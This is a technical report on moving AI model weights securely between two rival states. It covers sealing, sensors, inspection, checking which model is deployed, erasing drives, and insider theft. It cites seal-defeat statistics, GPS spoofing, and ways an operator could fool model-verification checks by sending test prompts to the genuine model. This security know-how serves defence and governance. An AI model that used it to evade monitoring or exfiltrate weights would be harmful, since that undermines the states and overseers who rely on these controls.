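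Under these rules, escorts cancel deliveries readily because restarting costs much less than a leak. If we assume that another ceremony and journey would cost $200,000 and replacing the model would cost $100 million, cancelling is worthwhile when there is more than a 1 in 500 chance that someone copied the drive and would later obtain the key. But a state could exploit this caution by having its customs officers challenge every delivery, especially when the other side urgently needs a corrected model. The agreement should therefore require a written explanation for each cancellation and refer repeated cancellations to a joint commission, while leaving escorts free to stop whenever they have doubts.

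## Sealing and monitoring the shipment

The escorts can see the outside of the container but not the drive inside it, and two of them might agree to ignore tampering. The states therefore add seals, cameras and sensors so that people who were not there could tell if the container had been opened.

### Building up the layers

A practical design uses two containers. In the shielded room at the training site, staff put the drive in a small metal box, and each state closes the box with its own seal. Thiergart and colleagues ban wireless devices from such rooms, so anything that transmits has to stay outside, in a larger case with its own batteries, sensors and antenna. The escorts put the box into this case, which each state also seals.

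Keeping transmitters out of the room also protects the encryption key. At one byte per second, leaking the 2 TB model by hiding it in sensor data would take more than 60,000 years, but leaking a 32-byte key from the encryption machine the same way would take only 32 seconds.

The case itself must show damage, because someone could cut through the back and repair the hole without touching the seal on the lid. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) describes a seal made of highly tempered glass that disintegrates if anyone tries to drill, saw or cut it. A lining of fine wires carrying a current works similarly, since a drill would break a wire and stop the current.

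Each state also points a camera at the case in the vehicles and on the aircraft. Uninterrupted video is hard to send from a moving aircraft, so the cameras record to sealed storage that both states open together at the end of the trip. A tracker inside the case reports its position, and other sensors detect light, movement or a change in the magnetic field near the lid. Johnston and Warner listed sensors like these at prices from under $1 to about $60.

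The sensors have to work reliably in transit. *The "Town Crier" Approach to Monitoring* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reports that microphones and force sensors fitted to an old delivery truck worked while it was parked but became unreliable on the road, mainly because the truck's suspension was worn. On an aircraft, a pressure sensor would raise an alarm during every climb unless its designers had allowed for the change in cabin pressure.

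Each sensor signs its readings with a private key stored inside it and sends the same message to the duty officers in both capitals. Each message contains the container number, the time, the reading and a counter that rises by one. A deleted message leaves a gap in the count, and a re-sent message repeats an old number. The signature shows which device sent the reading, but not that the reading is true. A light sensor covered with tape will keep sending correctly signed reports of darkness. Johnston, Timmons and Warner argue in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering* (2007) that even seals combined with standard encryption do not adequately protect monitoring data from physical and electronic attacks.

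### Detection on the road and on arrival

Some of this equipment raises an alarm while the container is moving, and the rest only leaves evidence for an inspector to find later. An immediate alarm lets the escorts stop the vehicle, check the container and perhaps catch a thief before they get away with the encrypted copy. Evidence found on arrival lets the receiving staff refuse the drive and the key holders destroy their shares.

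Detecting a theft afterward is too late to prevent the loss of most goods. But a thief who copies the encrypted drive still needs the key, so inspecting the seals the next morning can prevent the loss if nobody has released the key shares. Inspectors must therefore finish checking the seals and recordings before the key holders release their shares.

Johnston and Warner also point out that anyone who can't respond immediately doesn't need a real-time alarm. Over the sea, only the escorts and crew can respond, so the alarm should sound in the cabin as well as in the two capitals.

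A thief can defeat an ordinary alarm by blocking its signal. Johnston and colleagues instead use a device that sends an "All OK" signal every second for as long as it detects nothing wrong, so a missing signal serves as the warning. They named the method after the town criers who called out each hour that all was well.

To prevent forgery, the owner loads the device with a list of random bytes and keeps a copy. The device sends the next byte on the list each second, and a computer at headquarters checks it. If a sensor detects an intrusion, the device erases the rest of the list. A thief would then have to guess each byte, with a 1 in 256 chance of being right each second and about a 1 in 10²⁴ chance for ten seconds in a row. A 12-hour journey needs only 43,200 bytes. In the running example, each state would load its own secret list, and the device would send one byte from each list every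 second.

In the truck test of this idea, the receiver missed one signal out of 616,322 over 171 hours of monitoring, and the system detected all 16 intrusions in the main tests and another 30 in shorter ones. The evidence is encouraging but limited. The truck was moving for only about three of those hours, with the receiver in a car less than 50 metres behind it, and every intruder climbed into the cargo area, so subtler methods remain untested.

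Even at that low rate of loss, about 7% of 12-hour journeys would miss at least one signal, so a single missing byte can't be a reason to cancel. Johnston and colleagues would treat silence as an intrusion once it lasts longer than an attacker would need. Tunnels and airport buildings will cause longer gaps than the parked truck had, which is a good reason to send the signal over two different channels, such as a satellite link and a mobile network.

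Location data also needs a second source. Johnston and Warner's team claims to have been the first to show how easily someone can feed false signals to a GPS receiver, rather than just jam it. The escorts can check the tracker's position against the aircraft's navigation or a road sign. Radio identification tags are a poor way to confirm that the right box is in the case. *Challenges in national nuclear security need specific viable solutions*, a letter to Physics Today, warns that hobbyists can imitate such tags with inexpensive kits.

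### How seals have performed in tests

Roger Johnston led teams that tried to defeat security seals at two US government laboratories, first Los Alamos and later Argonne. In these studies, defeating a seal meant getting into the container without leaving evidence that the normal inspection for that seal would detect. Tearing a seal off did not count, because the inspector would see that it was missing.

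Johnston and Garcia (1996), in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, reported on 94 types of seal, including adhesive tapes, metal cables, bolts and three electronic devices. Argonne National Laboratory's later *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* covered 244 types, of which more than half were in use for critical applications and about 19% had a role in nuclear safeguards. Both teams defeated every type they studied, using only low-tech methods.

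| | Los Alamos, 1996 | Argonne, 2008–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of seal | 94 | 244 |
| Successful attacks | 132 | 393 |
| Time per attack | Mean 4.3 minutes; range 3 seconds to 125 minutes | Mean 1.4 minutes; median 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | Mean $56; range $0.15 to $750 | Mean $78; median $5 |
| Time to devise an attack | Not reported | Mean 2.3 hours; median 12 minutes |

The defeat times are for one well-practised person working alone. Expensive seals did hardly any better than cheap ones, since each extra dollar added only about 0.3 seconds to the defeat time in the Argonne data.

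These results are old, and outsiders can't check them for individual seals because the publications don't name the products. Johnston's teams were also developing their own alternatives, which gave them some interest in showing that existing seals were bad. But the seals were defeated so easily that even a much better one would still be weak. The median attack in the Argonne study took 12 minutes to devise, and a state laboratory could practise on the same model of seal for months.

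A thief copying the carrier drive would spend very little of the time on the seal. Defeating a typical seal would take 43 seconds, and copying 2 TB at 2 GB/s would take another 17 minutes. Using a drive that could be read at only 500 MB/s would add 50 minutes to the theft, far more than the average defeat time in either study. A slower drive wouldn't delay a thief who swapped it for a dummy, so somebody still has to watch the container.

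### Inspecting a seal

At a 2006 conference on seals in Santa Barbara, Johnston's team gave 71 tamper-detection experts a set of packages, some of which a college student had opened and closed again using low-tech methods. According to Johnston and Warner, the experts' answers were statistically no better than random guesses.

Johnston and Warner conclude that a seal is no better than its "use protocol", which covers everything from how the owner buys and stores the seals to how inspectors are trained and what happens to used seals. Defeating a seal mostly means fooling a person, so training can help. Argonne National Laboratory reported simple and inexpensive countermeasures for 60% of the attacks it studied, and these more often changed how people install and inspect the seal than the seal itself. Another 27% had feasible countermeasures that were harder or more expensive, and the remaining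 13% fell into neither group.

For the running example, a protocol might work as follows:

1. **Store.** Each state keeps its unused seals in its own safe and counts them, since a stolen blank makes a convincing replacement.
2. **Apply.** Inspectors photograph each seal from fixed angles and send the photographs to both capitals.
3. **Compare.** At the deployment site, new inspectors receive the photographs from their own capital, not from the escorts, and write down their findings before talking to the other side.
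4. **Test the inspectors.** Between deliveries, each state gives its inspectors a mixture of untouched seals and seals that colleagues have secretly opened and closed again.
5. **Remove.** Each state takes its used seals home for laboratory examination and then destroys them.

The fourth step is the most likely to be cut when the budget is tight. Without it, nobody knows whether the inspectors are better than the experts in Santa Barbara.

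Suppose someone has opened one container in a hundred. If inspectors catch nine out of ten openings and never raise a false alarm, finding a container's seals intact reduces the chance that it was opened from 1% to 0.1%. If the inspectors are only guessing, the chance stays at 1%.

### Unique markings and active seals

A serial number is easy to copy, so newer seals have markings that nobody can reproduce on purpose. In a 2009 exercise in dismantling a mock nuclear weapon, inspectors mixed glitter into an adhesive and applied it to the seals. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) explain that the inspectors photographed the random pattern of flakes and later checked the seals against the photographs. A computer can help by switching quickly between two pictures, so that a flake that has moved appears to jump.

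A physically unclonable function (PUF) uses the same principle at a smaller scale. It is a component with random manufacturing variations that an instrument can measure but a factory can't deliberately repeat. Either kind of marking prevents a thief from replacing the seal with a copy, but not from removing the genuine seal undamaged and putting it back.

Active seals contain electronics. Some used in nuclear inspections send pulses of light through a loop of optical fibre and record the time if someone breaks the loop, but an attacker may be able to erase that record before the inspector arrives. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) proposes "anti-evidence" seals to avoid this. The owner stores a secret number in the seal, and the seal deletes it if anyone opens the container. An inspector who finds the right number knows that the seal has not detected an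 opening, and a thief has nothing to erase or repair. Each state could store its own number in the same seal and check it on arrival.

Johnston and Warner list several problems with these seals, including battery life, false alarms, control of the secret numbers and the possibility of sneaking past the sensors. They also say that nobody seems interested in better seals.

In 2022, researchers in Bochum, Germany, placed a small radio inside a metal computer case and measured how its waves bounced off the walls and components. Under ideal conditions, this method detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick pushed 16 millimetres into the case. The equipment was stationary, so the method would need new tests on a rough road.

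An active seal could also trigger a self-encrypting drive to wipe its internal key, making the drive unreadable. This would defeat some thieves even if they later obtained the key shares. But a false alarm, such as a pothole triggering the sensor, would also destroy the delivery, at a cost of about $200,000 under the earlier assumptions. The designers would therefore need good evidence about false alarms before using this feature.

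The shipment still needs guards, even with seals, cameras and physical unclonable functions (PUFs). In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya treats these measures as one helpful layer but considers full assurance against tampering by a highly capable state unlikely in the near future, if ever. Cankaya notes that a state can practise on replicas in secret and attack the real equipment only once the method is reliable. The paper has no test data of its own on seals.

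### Equipment that both states can accept

The host state has reason to fear that the partner's sensor will spy on it, for example by recording through a hidden microphone or mapping the security arrangements at an airport. If the host supplies the sensor instead, the partner has reason to fear that it will report the container as closed even when someone has opened it. Johnston and colleagues call this the "Fundamental Dilemma" of treaty monitoring. In the running example, each state is the host for half of the journey, so each has both fears.

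The UK–Norway Initiative has tried some remedies. From 2007 the two countries studied how inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons could verify that another state had dismantled a nuclear weapon. In the 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear state called Torland and Britain played the inspecting state, Luvania. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the weapon's core.

The inspectors needed to know that a sealed container held the declared material, but a detailed radiation measurement could reveal the weapon's design. Engineers from both countries therefore developed an information barrier, a device that takes the full measurement, compares it with agreed criteria, shows only a green or red light, and then deletes the measurement. Each country built one from the joint design, using ordinary components that are easy to examine. Before the device was used, the inspectors could ask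 the host to swap any module, and they could take the original away to check for alterations.

A sensor for the drive's container can follow the same pattern and report only "closed" or "opened". It would worry the host much less than a camera would, and its simple task makes it easier to examine than the encryption machine at the training site.

The exercise did not test whether inspectors could catch a cheating host. Torland supplied all the equipment used inside the dismantlement facility, and nobody authenticated it during the exercise, although the barrier project addressed some of those issues. The UK government (2012) describes a second exercise the following year, in which the host again supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection.

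**Random selection.** As with the encryption machine, the states can pick one sensor at random to use and dismantle others. Johnston and colleagues recommend cheap commercial parts partly because the host can then offer many identical units. The inspectors can also take away the used sensor after the journey, so a host that had rigged it would risk being caught then as well as beforehand.

The parties need to settle in advance who may reject a unit. In a US–British exercise in 2010 and 2011, the monitoring side did not expect to have to justify its checks or its objections to equipment, while the host expected an equal say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that confusion and friction followed. For drives, the simplest rule is to let either side reject any unit before departure without giving a reason, as long as enough spares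 are available.

**Parallel devices.** Each state can also install a sensor of its own, after the other has examined an identical one. The states then have to decide whether one alarm is enough to stop the journey or both devices must agree. Assume that each device detects 90% of openings and raises a false alarm on 2% of journeys, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule for stopping | Openings detected | Journeys with a false stop | Openings detected if one device is rigged to stay silent |
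|---|---|---|---|
| Either device raises an alarm | 99% | 4% | 90% |
| Both devices raise an alarm | 81% | 0.04% | None |

The first rule is clearly better for rival states. At four deliveries a year, it would cause a false stop about once every six years. A state could rig its device to raise false alarms but would gain little, because either senior escort can already stop the journey.

### The comparison with nuclear material

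The obvious model for sealing and monitoring a shipment of weights is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards* (Johnston and Maerli, 2003) calls it the most important example of multinational nuclear treaty monitoring. IAEA inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in the rooms where the containers are kept, so that each can serve as a backup for the other.

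If the seals and cameras both fail, inspectors can still count the containers, weigh them and measure what is inside. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, and a careful measurement has a chance of detecting the loss of that much. Seals and cameras save inspectors from remeasuring everything on each visit.

Copying the carrier drive does not change its weight, serial number or hash, so checking them cannot reveal the theft. If the seals and cameras fail, no other measurement can restore confidence that the drive was not copied in transit. Even when they work, intact seals show only that the drive was probably not opened between sealing and inspection, and they cannot rule out a copy made at the training site before the drive was sealed. *Nuclear Safeguards and Security* (Johnston, Warner et al., 2005) warns against confusing inventory with security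 even for nuclear material, where an inventory can reveal a theft.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make a similar distinction within AI, arguing that states can place verifiable controls on chips more easily than on data or algorithms because chips are physical. A carrier drive is also physical, but a thief would want the data on it.

In some ways a drive is easier to safeguard than plutonium. A hash is exact, whereas every measurement of plutonium has an error that a patient thief might exploit by taking a little at a time. If an encrypted drive is stolen, the states can also destroy the key and leave the thief with useless data, but no one can make stolen plutonium harmless from a distance.

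Seals that do little to stop a thief may still be politically useful. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* argues that weak monitoring measures can build confidence, are easy to negotiate and get inspectors into buildings, where they learn a lot from informal contact. That may be true of a first agreement on model weights. But the seals might also give ministers false confidence and lead them to approve a later transfer that depends on the seals to prevent theft.

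### Responding to a signal

Equipment failures and attacks can look identical, and Cankaya describes two ways this ambiguity can undermine an agreement. The monitoring deters nobody if a cheat can explain every anomaly as a malfunction, and the agreement soon collapses if the other side treats every malfunction as cheating.

The states can prepare by sending dummy drives along the route and recording what fails. Suppose the camera and the sensors each cut out innocently on 5% of trips. If these faults are independent, both will occur on only one trip in 400, and rarely in the same minute. Losing both at once is therefore much more suspicious than either fault alone, provided that the camera and the sensors have separate batteries.

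| Signal | What it may mean | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Broken seal | Rough handling, a badly fitted seal or an opening | Photograph the seal and keep the container under joint guard. Return the drive and destroy the key shares unless other evidence satisfies both states that nobody opened it |
| Camera gap | A power or storage fault, or an attempt to hide something | Check the other camera, the sensor readings and the custody record for the same minutes. Withhold the key shares until both states accept an explanation |
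| Location jump | False or jammed satellite signals, a faulty tracker, or a tracker that someone has moved | Confirm that the container is in sight and establish the position by another method. Continue if both duty officers agree |
| Missing reading | A tunnel, a radio fault, jamming or a disabled sensor | Inspect the container after 30 seconds of silence. If the signal does not return when reception should be good, stop at the next safe place |

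The 30-second limit is only an example, and the states should set it by timing how quickly their own specialists can get at the drive. They should also count false alarms for each device and each stretch of the route. An attacker can set off false alarms on several journeys until the escorts stop taking them seriously, and a cluster of them at one airport may be the only warning of such an attack.

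## Checking, loading and erasing at the deployment site

The container reaches the deployment site at 16:30, and site staff sign for it at 17:00. In that half-hour, inspectors from both states examine the seals on the outer case, check its number against the transport plan and read the custody record from the first entry. If staff signed before these checks, nobody could later tell whether damage happened on the road or inside the building. The receipt should describe only the condition of the case, because nobody has seen the drive yet.

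### From the outer case to the chips

The outer case contains transmitters, so it stays outside the shielded room. Staff carry in the metal box, and the inspectors check its seals and watch the staff open it. They compare the number on the drive's label with the custody record, then with the number read electronically from the drive. These comparisons are better at catching mix-ups than theft, because a thief can copy a label and program a drive to return any number.

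Staff first connect the drive to a machine with no network connection, no keys and too little storage to keep what it reads. A drive contains its own small computer, which could attack any machine it is plugged into. Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data held in a staging area, physically separate from internal systems, until it passes screening. Screening can't reveal much about encrypted data, so the decision to admit it depends on its hash.

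Reading and hashing the full 3.84 TB takes 32 minutes at 2 GB/s. Each state should do this on its own reader and compare the result with the hash in its own copy of the key ceremony log. The readers stay in the room afterwards, because a reader with hidden storage could hold a complete encrypted copy.

Meanwhile, other inspectors review the camera recordings and sensor readings. If both states are satisfied, their key services release the shares to the machines that will run the model. A loading program decrypts the weights in protected memory, hashes each of the 400 weight files and compares the results with the signed manifest. Thiergart and colleagues would go further and keep the weights encrypted until they are inside the AI chip, which must block the host computer's access to its memory before decrypting them.

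The chips lose their contents when the power fails, so the site needs a stored copy to restart the model without another delivery. The states must encrypt this copy under a new key that they divide like the old one, so that every restart requires the consent of both. Once staff have read the copy back and checked its hash, they no longer need the carrier drive.

### When a delivery fails

The step at which a delivery fails helps to identify the cause:

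| Failure | Likely causes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The drive does not respond | Damaged electronics, or a dummy | Try the other state's reader, then use a spare or arrange a new delivery |
| The encrypted drive has the wrong hash | Altered data, a different drive or a faulty reader | Read it again on the other reader. If the hash is still wrong, refuse the drive and destroy the key shares |
| A key share is missing | A delayed key holder, a broken security module or theft | Use the state's other key holders, or wait until an agreed deadline |
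| The hash is right but decryption fails | A wrong key share | Compare the hashes of the shares with the ceremony log to see whose share is wrong |
| Decryption works but a weight file has the wrong hash | An error at the training site, or faulty memory at the deployment site | Decrypt on another machine. If the error remains, the training site checks its own files |

A drive usually detects damaged data and reports an error, so a drive that reads without errors but produces the wrong hash is more suspicious than one that doesn't work at all. A wrong hash suggests sabotage, a swap or a mistake more than secret copying, because copying doesn't change the hash.

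If three of a state's five key holders are missing and it can't supply its share, the drive should wait in jointly guarded storage for at most about three days, because a new delivery would take only that long.

The states can avoid some failures by packing a spare drive in the same box. If each drive has a 1% chance of arriving unreadable and the failures are independent, both would fail in one delivery out of 10,000. Buying the drives from different manufacturers guards against a shared design flaw, but dropping the box could still damage both. The spare is also another complete encrypted copy. It needs its own key, and both states must guard, count and destroy it.

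Sending the spare on a separate journey would also protect against a road accident, but the extra risk is probably not worth it. A failed delivery costs $200,000, so avoiding a 1% chance of an unreadable drive saves $2,000 on average. On the earlier assumption, the extra journey has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious loss of custody, which would cost $100 million if the thief also obtained the key. If the thief has more than a 2% chance of getting the key, the expected cost exceeds $2,000, even before paying the escorts. A spare in the same box adds much less risk, because a thief who opened the box could copy the main drive anyway.

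### Confirming which model is running

State B wants to know that it has received the model State A declared, and State A wants to know that State B is not running an altered version. Both can start by comparing the hashes with the manifest, since a match shows that the program loaded the right files.

The weights may change form when they are loaded. The example model might run on two servers with eight GPUs each, and the loading program has to divide the weights among them. It may also rearrange them or round them to 8 bits. Any such change produces different hashes, so the program should hash both the original files and the converted weights for later checks to use. Those hashes are only as trustworthy as the program and its attestation.

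A hash also covers only the data it was computed from. A 20 GB set of additional parameters, or hidden instructions added to every request, can change the model's behaviour while leaving the original weights intact, so the manifest must list everything the program loads. Even then, the check at 19:00 can't rule out a later swap.

**Test prompts.** The states can also check the model's behaviour. Before departure, the training site runs a set of secret prompts with random sampling switched off and records the answers. The deployment site runs the same prompts, and the inspectors compare the two sets of answers.

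An honest site may still produce different text, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of the calculation. In a common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million changes nothing:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Different chips, or the same chips handling a different number of requests at once, may add numbers in a different order, which can change the results slightly. These tiny differences occasionally change which token scores highest, and the rest of the answer may then change. If this happened at one token in 1,000 (an assumed rate), about 61% of 500-token answers would match completely.

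Inspectors get a better test by giving the deployed model the recorded answer and checking which token it would choose next at each position, because a single disagreement then doesn't affect later positions. Over 100 answers of 500 tokens each, the right model would disagree at about 50 of the 50,000 positions. If another fine-tuned version disagreed at 2% of them, or about 1,000, the inspectors could easily tell the two apart. The states can measure beforehand how often the same model disagrees between the two sites' machines by running a public model on both.

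Test prompts are poor at finding small, deliberate changes. A hidden flaw triggered only by a particular phrase will go unnoticed unless a prompt contains that phrase. Operators who recognise the tests can also send them to the genuine model and all other requests to a different one. The inspectors should therefore mix the tests with ordinary requests and use each test only once. State A's site can produce new tests from its own copy of the model.

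**Repeated checks.** RAND recommends regularly verifying the integrity of model weights, and random timing makes these checks much more effective. Suppose State B runs a different model for one hour a day. One check a day at a random time has about a 4% chance of catching this on any given day, and a 72% chance over 30 days. Checking at a random moment in every hour has at least a 75% chance of catching it on the first day.

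Each check can cover a single block of weights, which is usually enough to expose a completely different model. An inspector sends the block's number and a fresh random number. The machine hashes the block and the random number together, and State A's site does the same with its own copy. The random number prevents the deployment site from answering from a stored list of hashes.

However, the site could keep the genuine weights on a disk to answer such checks while serving users with another model. Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous verification of attestations, with tamper-evident logs, which would make this substitution harder if the chips are sound. Shavit's proposal for chips to record hashes of their own weights would also help, because the hashes are taken from the memory the chip is using.

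### Ending the life of the carrier drive

After loading, the carrier drive still holds a complete encrypted copy of the model. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) gives the US government's general advice on erasing such devices. The final text, NIST SP 800-88 Revision 2, replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. It does not automatically apply to national security systems, for which the NSA has its own manual.

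Their July 2025 draft describes three levels of erasure. Clearing a drive protects its data from someone who reads it through the drive's normal connection. Purging makes recovery infeasible even in an advanced laboratory, while leaving the drive potentially usable. Destroying gives the same protection as purging and makes the drive unusable.

Flash drives are harder to erase because they can't overwrite data in place. A flash drive writes the new version somewhere else and leaves the old one until it reuses the space. Wei, Grupp and colleagues saved 1,000 small files on a drive and found up to 16 old copies of some of them (*Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, 2011). The drives they tested also had 6% to 25% more memory than their stated capacity.

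To test erasure, Wei and colleagues filled drives with a recognisable pattern, erased them, took them apart and read the memory chips directly. Their equipment cost $1,000, and they estimated a simpler version would cost as little as $200.

| Method | Result in 2011 |
|---|---|
| Built-in erase command | Eight of 12 drives claimed to support it. Of the seven that the team could check, four erased reliably |
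| Overwriting the whole drive | Two passes were usually enough, but one drive kept about 1% of its data after 20 |
| Overwriting single files | None of the 13 methods worked reliably, and some left most of a file |
| Demagnetising | All the data survived on all seven chips |
| Deleting the drive's internal key | Took less than a second, but the team could not verify it |

Of the three drives on which the built-in erase command failed, one reported success with all its data still intact. On the other two, the command worked only if someone had recently reset the drive, but these drives did report the failure.

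These figures don't give a failure rate for modern drives, since the sample was small and the products are out of date. Erase commands have also improved. In 2011, none of the 12 drives supported a new command, not yet finalised, for erasing every block that held user data, including blocks the user can't reach. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft treats standardised commands of this kind as a normal way to purge a drive and refers to a 2022 engineering standard for details. It advises against the old practice of overwriting a disk many times and warns that overwriting can't reach all of a flash drive.

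Wei and colleagues concluded that drives need erase commands whose results the user can verify. The draft instead accepts that users must trust the manufacturer, and does not generally ask them to examine a drive's contents after erasure. That is sensible for an office disposing of laptops, but two rival states need evidence that doesn't come from the drive.

For a drive the size of the carrier drive, 6% to 25% of extra memory would be 230 to 960 GB, and 960 GB is enough to hold the example model compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Destroying the encryption key makes any data left in the extra memory useless, a method that Chandramouli and Hibbard call cryptographic erase. Their draft recommends it only if the data was encrypted before it reached the drive and every copy of the key is destroyed, including backups.

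Dividing the key makes the last condition easier to meet, because either state can destroy enough of its own shares without relying on the other. But the encryption machine and later the loading machines briefly held the whole key in memory, and neither state can prove that nobody recorded it, so the states should destroy the drive as well.

| Method | Time | Evidence for the two states | What may survive |
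|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying the key | Minutes | Each state destroys its own shares | The encrypted data and any secret copy of the key |
| Overwriting | 32 minutes per pass at 2 GB/s | They can read back the accessible memory | Encrypted data in the spare memory |
| Physical destruction | Perhaps a few hours | They watch the chips being destroyed | Copies made earlier |

According to the draft, bending a drive or shooting a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can read. The draft also advises against shredding and pulverising for all but the least sensitive data, because modern chips store so much in a small area. Burning the chips to ash or melting them is safer. Before the drive is destroyed, inspectors can open it and compare its chips with those in a dismantled drive from the same batch, which may reveal undeclared memory.

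Both states then sign a certificate. In the draft, this certificate records the drive's maker, model and serial number, the method and tool used, and who checked the result, when and where.

### Counting the copies

Chandramouli and Hibbard point out in their draft that if an organisation loses track of its media earlier, erasure certificates show only that it erased particular devices, not that it erased all of them. The two states therefore need a count of the drives that begins when staff write them.

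Suppose that the fourth delivery includes a spare. The main drive does not respond on arrival, so staff load the model from the spare and destroy it. The states also destroy the key shares for the main drive and send it back under escort, so that both can examine it at the training site. Two days later, inspectors compare the ledger with what they find:

| Item | Ledger | Inspectors' finding |
|---|---|---|
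| Carrier drives written | 2 | 2 |
| Carrier drives delivered | 2 | 2 |
| Carrier drives destroyed | 1 | 1 |
| Carrier drives returned | 1 | 1 |
| Stored copies at the training site | 1 | 1 |
| Stored copies at the deployment site | 1 | 1 |
| Copies in the memory of running chips | 1 | 1 |
| Backups | 0 | 0 |
| Crash dumps | 0 | None declared |
| Data written to the deployment site's disks | 2,003 GB | 2,603 GB |

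The carrier drives are all accounted for, since the states wrote two, destroyed one and returned one. The discrepancy is in the last row. Disks keep a running total of the data written to them. The site should have written 2,000 GB for the stored copy and about 3 GB of logs, but the total includes another 600 GB that is unexplained.

The inspectors see in the attestation log that one of the two servers proved its identity to the key services at 19:10 and again at 19:31, so it must have restarted while loading the model. The approved software included a crash-reporting program that nobody had switched off. When the server failed, the program saved the contents of the server's memory to a system disk. The file contains 600 GB of readable weights, or 30% of the model.

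The states have to destroy the whole disk, because Wei and colleagues found that erasing a single file can leave its data behind. They also have to add the incident to the ledger, remove the program from the approved software and establish who could have accessed the disk during those two days. If the disk left the guarded room, they should assume that somebody has copied the file.

This discrepancy surfaced because the disk totals and the attestation log, neither of which the crash program controlled, did not match the ledger. A state that had rigged its disks could make them report a lower total. As at the training site, the count would also miss a copy on an undeclared device.

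## Theft by insiders

An employee can copy the weights before they are encrypted, or a technician can copy them from a running machine after the states have destroyed the drive. In either case, the seals, hashes and ledger entries will show nothing wrong. These insiders don't have to break in, because their jobs give them access to the building or the drive. They may want money, hold a grudge or be acting under threat from a foreign intelligence service. A host state that organises the theft itself has far more power over the site and is a separate problem.

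### Where a thief could get a usable copy

A stolen copy is usable only if the thief can read it. In the running example, the opportunities look like this:

| Point | What is within reach | Who is close to it | People who would have to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training site, before encryption | Readable weights, earlier checkpoints, backups | Researchers, administrators, maintenance contractors | One, or two if the site enforces a two-person rule |
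| Encryption | Readable weights and the complete key, for about 80 minutes | Custodians and inspectors | Everyone watching, or whoever prepared the machine |
| Road | An encrypted drive | Escorts, drivers, aircraft crew | Eight |
| Deployment site, after decryption | Readable weights in the chips | Operators, technicians, contractors | One or two |

To steal the weights on the road, a thief would need one escort from each state to ignore the copying and three key holders from each state to give up their shares of the key. If somebody has secretly recorded the complete key in the encryption machine, the thief needs only that recording and the two escorts. Before the weights are encrypted, a single researcher with permission to read the files may be able to steal them alone.

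A thief also has more time to steal the weights inside the buildings than on the road. With four releases a year, each version runs at the deployment site for about 2,200 hours, while the drive carrying it spends 12 hours in transit.

Some insiders mean no harm. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has revised its guide to insider threats for the first time since 2020. The revision appeared shortly after a controversy over the agency's acting director, who had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception. Similarly, a researcher at a training site might keep a checkpoint on an extra machine to finish an experiment, leaving a readable, unguarded copy that someone could later steal.

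### RAND's theft routes

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine classes, and finds that attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real systems. One class, human intelligence, covers bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, pressuring the organisation and using approved access. Another class includes poorly protected extra copies and suppliers with access to information. Insiders can also help with many of the digital and physical methods.

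The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about how feasible the human intelligence routes were for different attackers, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk and that reducing it deserves significant effort. Only two of the 32 specialized in insider threats. RAND's scores also rate only how feasible an attack is, so a developer can't use them to estimate how likely its own staff are to steal.

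*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes many American AI developers as relative newcomers with little experience of sophisticated espionage. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, considers China's incentives to steal American models mixed but growing. Beijing restricts American AI services in China and may fear hidden triggers in foreign models. But the best models now give a tactical advantage in hacking, and China can examine an unreleased model only by stealing it.

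RAND's defences against insiders begin at SL3, because SL2's threat model excludes insiders. At SL3, a developer keeps the weights in a few central places and cuts the number of people with access. Everyone else uses the model through software that doesn't let them read the whole file. An outside team tests these defences by acting as an insider. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity. At SL5, nobody works near the weights unsupervised, and the developer provides personal protection for the people who handle them, so that they are harder to threaten.

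SL5 also calls for rules that stop even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Preparing a carrier drive is an exception to those rules, so it gives an insider a legitimate reason to connect a storage device and read the entire file.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impossible. If each person with access independently had a 0.5% chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 9.5% with 20 people and 63% with 200.

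### Comparing the three stages

Suppose that an insider has a 10% chance of obtaining a usable copy at the training site, a 2% chance on the road and a 5% chance at the deployment site. These figures are assumptions, and so is their independence. The weights remain safe only if nobody steals them at any stage, so the overall risk is

1 − (0.90 × 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.162, or 16.2%.

Perfect transport would remove the middle risk and leave

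1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.145, or 14.5%.

Modest improvements inside the buildings would achieve at least as much:

| Change | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| None | 16.2% |
| Perfect transport | 14.5% |
| Training-site risk falls from 10% to 8% | 14.3% |
| Deployment-site risk falls from 5% to 2.5% | 14.0% |
| Training-site risk falls from 10% to 5% | 11.6% |

The 2% is probably too high for a single well-run journey. Earlier calculations were based on a serious loss of custody on one journey in 1,000, and the thief would still need the key. If the figure were 0.1%, perfect transport would lower the overall risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

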